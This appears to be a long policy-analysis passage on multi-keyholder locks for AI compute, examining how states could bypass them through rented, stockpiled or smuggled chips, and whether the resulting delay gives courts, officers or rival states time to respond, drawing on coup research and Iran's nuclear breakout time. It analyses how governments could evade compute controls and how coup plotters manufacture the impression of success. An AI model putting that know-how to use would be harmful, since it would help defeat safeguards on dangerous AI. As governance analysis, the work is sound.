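A state can get computing power faster by renting it than by buying hardware. Epoch AI notes in a study of chip smuggling that current American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power abroad, subject to some restrictions. Other governments could rent too. But a cloud company can cancel the rental, so renting works better for a state that hides its purpose than for one that has openly seized a data center.

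For a government like the UAE's, the chips already in the country may matter more than any it could buy later. The 35,000 GB300s that the United States approved for G42 amount to nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger, and none of them needs a keyholder's signature. If a scheme governed only the newest cluster in a country, the older chips there would be the obvious replacement.

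### Why a state may need far less

The estimates so far measure a state's need against the largest data centers, which is reasonable for training a frontier model. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run in 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. But many of the dangerous things a government might do with AI don't require training a new model.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips in one cluster can run the finished model, as Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out in *The Closing Window*. The weights of the best open models take up about 1 terabyte and would fit in the memory of about 13 H100s. A state that has copied a model from a seized cluster, or downloaded a published one, can therefore start using it almost at once.

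How much more it needs depends on how many tasks it wants the model to do at once. A small team of AI agents looking for weaknesses in a rival's software might need a few hundred chips. Reading every message a large population sends would take far more, perhaps as many as a training run. A state that settled for 1,000 B300s would pay about $40 million, at roughly $40,000 each. The chips would draw about 2 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably, and would be few enough to smuggle.

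A given number of H100-equivalents can also run more AI agents each year. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A keyholder who judged a state's chips only by peak performance would therefore underestimate how many agents those chips could run.

Researchers also keep finding more efficient training methods. Barnett cites estimates that these reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the slow end, a training run that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 33,000 next year and 11,000 the year after. At the fast end, it would need fewer than 2,000 after one year.

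These gains shorten the replacement time because the number of chips the state needs falls while it collects them. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the state that gets a twentieth of new chips and needs a fifth of today's stock reaches its target in about 11 months instead of 21. At faster rates of progress, the first few shipments might be enough.

Relying on more efficient methods works only if the state wants a particular ability, such as a model that can write convincing propaganda or design a known kind of weapon. A state that wants to match its rivals gains little from these methods, since its rivals use them on more chips. The state also has to know the methods. Companies publish some and keep others secret, and a government that has driven away its researchers may struggle to apply either.

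Keyholders can therefore delay the training of a new frontier model much longer than they can delay the use of a finished one. They have the most influence before they approve a training run. Once the model exists, the security of its developer's storage may matter more than any shortage of chips.

### Stockpiling before the break

A state that plans to defy its keyholders can begin stockpiling chips years in advance. If it collects enough before others notice, it can replace the governed compute without further delay.

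A government could build a large secret stockpile by diverting a small share of new chips. The world's stock has doubled twice in the past 18 months, so three-quarters of today's 40 million H100-equivalents are new. A government that had set aside 0.5% of those new chips would now have 150,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice what Epoch AI thinks is running at Horinger.

Chinese companies have already stockpiled on this scale, though they collected parts rather than finished chips. Before American export controls took effect in December 2024, they built up more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1 to 2 million of Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It supported Huawei's production for about two years, which suggests that announcing a restriction long before it begins can defeat much of its purpose. A keyholder scheme that exempted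 chips bought before a certain date would create the same incentive to stockpile.

Locks would also encourage stockpiling in states with no plan to cheat. If a government fears that foreign keyholders will one day refuse to sign, a reserve of unlocked chips is sensible insurance, much like an oil reserve. Other governments could not easily tell whether the reserve was insurance or preparation for cheating.

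The more chips are already untracked, the harder a stockpile would be to notice. Epoch AI could not match about 4.5 million AI chips to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China, while the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Knowing a chip's owner also does not reveal its location. By September 2026, Epoch AI's map of AI data centers covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*), up from the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported. Most of the missing sites are not secret, but they would make a hidden cluster harder to pick out.

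### How governments could lose the option of restraint

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) examines the broader question of whether governments that one day want to stop dangerous AI development will still be able to. It assumes an agreement that bans training runs above a certain size, gathers large groups of chips into monitored data centers, and tracks new chips from the factory. Multi-keyholder control relies on much the same conditions. If enough chips exist outside the monitored sites, a state can ignore the keyholders as easily as it can ignore the agreement.

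Untracked hardware is one way that control over compute could be lost. Smuggled chips leave few records, and countries that refuse to take part may acquire large numbers of chips legally. Barnett expects that governments that foresee a ban might stockpile chips to keep an unmonitored capability, or refuse to declare the chips in secret military data centers. Even an honest government would have trouble proving to a rival that it had no hidden chips. He thinks economic pressure or threats of force might be enough to manage a few uncooperative states, but that tracking would become impractical if such states had enough chips.

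He also rates how hard each kind of loss would be to reverse:

- **Difficult to reverse:** existing chips spread too widely to track, or new factories make chips that nobody monitors.
- **Almost impossible to reverse:** researchers discover much more efficient training methods, or someone develops or releases a catastrophically dangerous model.
- **Reversible:** someone finds a way to fool the monitors on chips, which engineers may be able to correct.

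Nobody can prove they have deleted every copy of a model, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips. If a dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it. Barnett thinks this would be much harder than restricting training, so he wants governments to act before such a model exists.

New chips should be easier to track than old ones, since a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Barnett therefore recommends keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. He would also have small customers rent computing power instead of buying chips, so that the chips stay in large data centers, which are easier to track. Location checks on new chips would also help if owners could not switch them off.

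The paper does not say when the option will disappear. Barnett argues that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and that governments may recognize the limit only after passing it. The range of 3 to 60 for yearly efficiency gains supports him, since a cluster too small to matter at the low end could train a dangerous model within a year or two at the high end. This uncertainty also makes it difficult to persuade a government to adopt restrictions now. Tracking chips and limiting their sale has immediate costs for companies and customers, while the benefit depends on a future decision to restrain AI that governments may never make.

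Every month that factories ship unlocked chips, they add to the supply a state could use instead of governed ones. At the current rate, that supply doubles in about nine months. Locks on new chips would stop it from growing, but the unlocked chips already sold would remain useful for years.

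## When delay is worth having

Like the locks on nuclear bombs, a lock on AI compute that a state will eventually break can still be useful if somebody intervenes first. The value of the delay therefore depends on what other people can do in that time.

### A test for delay

Call T the time a state needs to get the computing power it wants by its fastest route. Other people need time to detect what it is doing (D), to decide on a response (C) and to act (A), which together make up their response time. The delay helps if

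T > D + C + A

and if the response then works.

Because the state chooses the route, only the quickest one counts. If breaking the locks would take 14 months, gathering other chips five months, and frightening two more keyholders three weeks, then T is three weeks, and better locks would not lengthen it. Secrecy helps the state by lengthening D. If the state needs three months and prepares unnoticed for two of them, its opponents have one month left.

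Suppose a president has lost an election and has ten weeks left in office. The president wants to stay in power but doubts that the police will cooperate, so plans to train an AI system that can track opponents and direct police drones. The keyholders refuse to approve the training run. The president seizes the cluster, and government engineers need three months to get it working.

The keyholders announce the seizure, so the public knows about it within a day. Courts can rule within weeks in urgent cases. Anthropic waited 27 days for its injunction, and the steel companies got a final ruling 55 days after Truman's seizure. During those weeks, legislators, governors and police chiefs can say publicly whom they will obey when the term ends on day 70. At that point the president still depends on people who can refuse orders.

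Now suppose the leader already controls the courts, the army and a nuclear arsenal, and wants the cluster to design weapons. Foreign governments find out just as fast. They take two months to agree on sanctions, which may need years to have much effect, and none of them will risk a war.

| | Defeated president | Entrenched leader |
|---|---|---|
| Others notice | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| They decide what to do | By day 55 | By day 60 |
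| Their response takes effect | Day 70 | Years later, if ever |
| The cluster is ready | Day 90 | Day 90 |

The entrenched leader's rivals could still use the three months to prepare, for example by fixing software that the new weapons might attack. This would give them some protection, but it would not stop the leader from getting the weapons.

### How quickly coups succeed or fail

The defeated president's plan fails because people decide in time not to cooperate. Research on coups gives some idea of how, and how quickly, people make that decision. Singh's *Seizing Power* examines 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants.

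Singh compares coups to coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what others will do. Officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid a civil war, so they back whichever side they expect their colleagues to back. Other scholars had compared coups to battles, which the stronger side wins, or to elections, in which officers back the side they prefer.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can override an officer's preferences. Suppose an officer gains nothing from backing the loser, 1 from backing a successful coup, and 1.5 from backing a government that survives. If p is the chance that the coup succeeds, joining it is better when

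p > 1.5 × (1 − p),

which means when p is above 60%. An officer who prefers the government will therefore still join a coup that looks likely enough to win.

Plotters try to make p look high, and their opponents need to make it look low. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, Singh says plotters should take over the main broadcasters and announce that they have already succeeded. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's side. But *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) explains that Yeltsin's supporters persuaded the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the coup, and the plotters called off their attack on the parliament.

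These contests are usually short. The Soviet coup lasted three days. Turkey's 2016 coup attempt "unraveled within hours", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Anatomy of Turkey's Botched Coup* (2016). The political scientists Powell and Thyne, whose list of coups is widely used, count a coup as successful once the plotters have held power for seven days.

A license that lasts a week could therefore outlast the whole coup. Plotters who captured a running cluster could use what remained of its license to spread propaganda or attack communications until the outcome was clear. Locks would do more against a leader who needed months to train an AI system that could replace soldiers. That leader would have to keep officers convinced of success throughout the training, much longer than most plotters have to.

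### Whether breaking a lock would rally opponents

To resist together, people need common knowledge, meaning that each knows what has happened and knows that the others know it too. Singh thinks broadcasts create it well, while Twitter spreads information widely but privately. A report that a government had seized a cluster could reach millions of people without any of them being sure that others would act on it.

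A seizure has some advantages as a signal because it happens on a particular day and people can agree beforehand on what it means, whereas they may argue for months about whether an emergency is genuine. Keyholders could prepare a joint statement and deliver it on live television within hours. They should probably appear in person. Singh thinks Turkey's plotters lost credibility by having a newscaster read an anonymous statement, because a general who appears in person shows that he believes he can win. Keyholders who had kept their identities secret would lack credibility for the same reason.

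The signal could also fail, or help the government. Few people know what a keyholder is, and officials could say they were removing foreign interference or repairing a fault. If the cluster were running again the next morning, officers might conclude that the leader was winning and decide to obey. A lock that held for three months would make it obvious that the leader couldn't get the cluster running. But if engineers broke the locks quietly, outsiders might not notice. Keyholders could publish the date the last license expired, so that outsiders would know to ask why the site was still using so much electricity.

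Orbach points out that seven of the eight coups Singh studied in depth took place in Ghana, and that the sample excludes coups before 1950. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers were leaning toward the rebels until the emperor, whom soldiers regarded as divine, ordered the army to crush the revolt. In Turkey, crowds surrounded tanks and every major opposition party condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that ideology and civilians matter more than Singh allows. This is fairly good news for keyholders, because they are civilians and would appeal mainly to other civilians.

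A more serious objection for AI is that most of the statistics leave out self-coups, such as a president seizing a cluster in order to stay in power. Researchers don't usually count self-coups as coups, and Powell and Thyne's definition covers only attempts to remove the leader in office. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, questions why Singh included a 1975 self-coup in Ghana, in which the country's ruler purged officers and concentrated power. The statistics also come largely from a different kind of country. Singh says in Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) that consolidated democracies and consolidated autocracies rarely if ever have successful coups, and most large clusters are in one or the other.

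Slow democratic backsliding would probably produce no signal. A government that replaces keyholders by law always has valid licenses and never has to break the chips' locks, so there is no day when everyone learns that something has changed. Keyholders could create such a day by promising to stop signing licenses once any government controls too many keys. Even then, a police chief would have to believe that colleagues would disobey orders over a change in the rules for appointing keyholders, which is hard to imagine.

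### Iran's one-year breakout time

Governments have already used a delay test to design an arms control agreement. In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear program. The limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one nuclear weapon. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), the American negotiators had instructions to seek a breakout time of one year and keep it there for at least a decade.

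Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the type that fuels a nuclear explosion, and weapons-grade uranium contains about 90%. Machines called centrifuges raise the share. The deal let Iran keep 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67% and run 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest design. A simplified model in *Coming Up Short* shows how these limits lead to roughly a year:

- One weapon needs about 25 kilograms of 90% uranium, which takes about 1,000 kilograms of 3.67% uranium to make.
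- Iran already has 300 kilograms and has to produce the other 700. If it also installs about 340 more centrifuges each month, this takes seven months.
- Enriching all of it to 90% takes just under two more months.
- Rearranging the centrifuges for the higher level takes further time and brings the total close to a year.

The breakout estimate depended on how fast Iran could bring idle equipment into use, and an estimate of replacement time for AI chips depends on the same thing. Iran could keep roughly 14,000 more centrifuges, mainly for spare parts, and one critic called the idea that it would leave them in storage during a breakout "laughable". Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* agreed that Iran would use them, but said it would need considerable time to install and balance thousands of machines.

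Endtime's *State Dep’t Clarifies Obama’s ‘Muddled’ Words on Iran Nuclear Breakout Time* quotes President Obama as saying that if Iran expelled the inspectors and tried to build a bomb, "we'd have over a year to respond". Three critics doubted that a year was enough: Michael Hayden, a former CIA director; Olli Heinonen, a former senior official at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); and Ray Takeyh, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations. In a March 2015 article, republished as Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, they wrote that American agencies might need months to confirm a violation. The IAEA might then spend months arguing with Iran about access, and the UN Security Council would need at least a few more to agree on sanctions, which would take time to have an effect. The critics also expected Iran to cheat in small steps, each too minor to cause a crisis.

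Other experts thought a shorter warning would be enough, because they had a faster response in mind. Iran International's *US Officials* reports that Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, considered six months enough to respond to an open breakout, with force if necessary. The think tank JINSA (2022) warned that less than two months could be too short to detect a breakout and respond effectively. A year's warning might therefore be more than enough for an air strike but too short for sanctions.

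The one-year figure did not last after the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the next year. Estimates of the breakout time had fallen to between three and six months by June 2020 (Arms Control Association, *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*, 2020). By June 2022 it was under ten days (Arms Control Association, *The Last Chance to Restore Compliance with the 2015 Iran Nuclear Deal*). A new deal could not fully restore the delay, because Iran had learned to build better centrifuges and install them faster. *Coming Up Short* estimates that even if Iran gave up every centrifuge and all its enriched uranium, it would need only six or seven months to break out. Locks on chips could lose value in the same way, since a state that returned a seized cluster would still know how to unlock it.

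In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged all but one of its enrichment plants. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, and they have never seen the remaining plant, at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The bombing set back Iran's program but made any further work harder to detect.

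Breakout time is an imperfect guide to AI compute. Iran would gain little from half a bomb's worth of uranium, and even with enough for a bomb, it would need perhaps another year or two to build a weapon. A state with half the chips it wants, however, can already run trained models. IAEA inspectors also measured Iran's uranium and counted its centrifuges, but nobody has a comparable inventory of AI chips.

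### Why a few months might matter

Some researchers expect AI systems to take over AI research and greatly speed it up. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) calculate that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into one year. At that rate, a three-month delay would hold back two and a half years of progress at the present pace.

MacAskill makes a related argument in his plan for an international AGI project, writing that being able to pause "for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable" during such a period. Once AI systems can do research, far more labor will be available for safety work, so a month gained then could be worth much more than a month gained now. Keyholders could provide that month by declining to renew a license. Researchers can use the time even if nobody defeats the state.

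The argument depends on a rapid speedup, but Forethought notes that MacAskill now thinks it more likely that better software alone would speed up progress only modestly. The argument also works best if nobody else is close behind. MacAskill's project would have at least a short monopoly on developing AGI, whereas pausing one cluster might only let another country catch up.

Faster progress can also shorten the delay. If training methods improve ten times as fast, a state will soon need fewer chips, and AI systems may help its engineers break the locks. Judges and parliaments would probably not speed up as much. A lock that holds for three months could then still give people too little time to respond, even if AI advances as much in those months as it would in years at today's pace.

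### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Other countries might sabotage a state that nobody can restrain by ordinary means. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that major powers will do this to any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI. Such a rival could lose control of a vastly superior AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate terms to everyone else. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

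The proposed responses start with spying and escalate:

1. Intelligence agencies spy on the project.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable cooling systems or power plants.
4. Missiles or bombs hit the data centers.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this situation already exists without a treaty, because large data centers are easy to find and currently impossible to defend against hypersonic missiles. Building them underground could take three to five times as long. A government that expects sabotage should therefore not begin. To keep the threat from causing an accidental war, they recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear in advance, place data centers far from cities, and allow inspections.

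Locks could make it safer for states to threaten attacks on a rival's AI cluster. A state that seized a cluster and expelled its foreign keyholders would give its rivals a clear sign, so they would have less need to guess from intelligence reports. If they also knew that the locks would hold for three months, they could try diplomacy and then covert sabotage before considering missiles. Without a delay, they might feel they had to strike immediately.

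Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that such a standoff would be stable. States would need to see one another's projects clearly and be able to sabotage them, and they could lose both abilities if frontier AI stopped needing thousands of advanced chips. Security at the projects would also have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for foreign governments to get in. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

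Iran's experience supports some of their doubts. After its enrichment plants were bombed, the outside world could see much less of the program, so the next decision about whether to attack will rest on worse information. The UAE's reported plan to put sensitive data centers inside mountains suggests that hosts will also try to make attacks harder. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026) adds that being close to a bomb can deter a country's enemies but can also invite a preventive attack. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Bombing data centers in the United States or China, which do, would be far more dangerous, so the threat is least believable against the states with the most compute.

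Sabotage is also a poor answer to a domestic power grab. Foreign governments might attack a data center to protect themselves, but they have much less reason to risk a war so that another country's voters can remove their president.

### The costs of relying on delay

A control that only delays a state may give its leader a reason to act sooner. A leader who expects the keyholders to refuse next year might seize the cluster this year, or before the locks are in place. In a made-up example, a leader who waits has a 50% chance of getting the compute for a power grab without keyholders and a 10% chance with them, while seizing the cluster works 20% of the time. The leader would wait if there were no keyholders and try to seize the cluster if there were. The keyholders would therefore provoke an attempted seizure, but cut the leader's chance of getting the compute from 50% to 20%. A failed seizure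 can still kill people, but an early attempt also has to use less capable AI, which leaves the leader more dependent on people who can refuse.

A government with a hidden stockpile of chips can use up a delay before anyone else knows it has begun. American intelligence agencies thought Iran would be more likely to build a bomb at secret sites than at inspected ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. Keyholders could plan for this by assuming a substantial hidden reserve of chips in every estimate. Some governments would stockpile chips even without keyholders, because they fear export bans.

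Countries outside the scheme could gain from each refusal, especially if AI research is moving fast. A government whose keyholders delay it for three months while a rival keeps training may never catch up. The best answer is that keyholders cause this delay only when they refuse, and they could approve ordinary research in days. Members could also agree on a release clause that loosens the rules if an outside country exceeds a set amount of compute. That would reassure governments, but it would give each of them a reason to exaggerate how much compute the rival had.

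In an emergency, such as a pandemic or a large cyberattack, even a few days' delay could be too long. A veto limited to training runs would leave most urgent work unaffected. Keyholders could also keep a small part of the cluster available at all times, but as models become more capable, a reserve small enough to be safe from misuse might be too small to help much.

False confidence may be the hardest drawback to notice. Politicians who believe that locks guarantee three months of delay may neglect courts, inspections and the security of finished models. Breakout time had a similar effect on the debate about Iran. It became the main measure of danger, although it measures a country's capability, not its intent. Crisis Group says that breakout time is "estimated rather than calculated", and that experts using the same data reached different answers.

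Publishing a range instead of one number would help, as would paying outside teams to attack the locks. Governments also need to test how quickly they can respond. NTI's *Eric Brewer on the Iranian Nuclear Program's Entry Into Dangerous New Territory* reports that, after Iran's breakout time had shrunk, Brewer recommended faster detection and response, including daily inspections. Keyholders, courts and allied governments could similarly rehearse their response to a seizure, from the first missed report to an order that somebody has to carry out. If the rehearsal took five months, they would know that a three-month lock was too weak or that their response was too slow.
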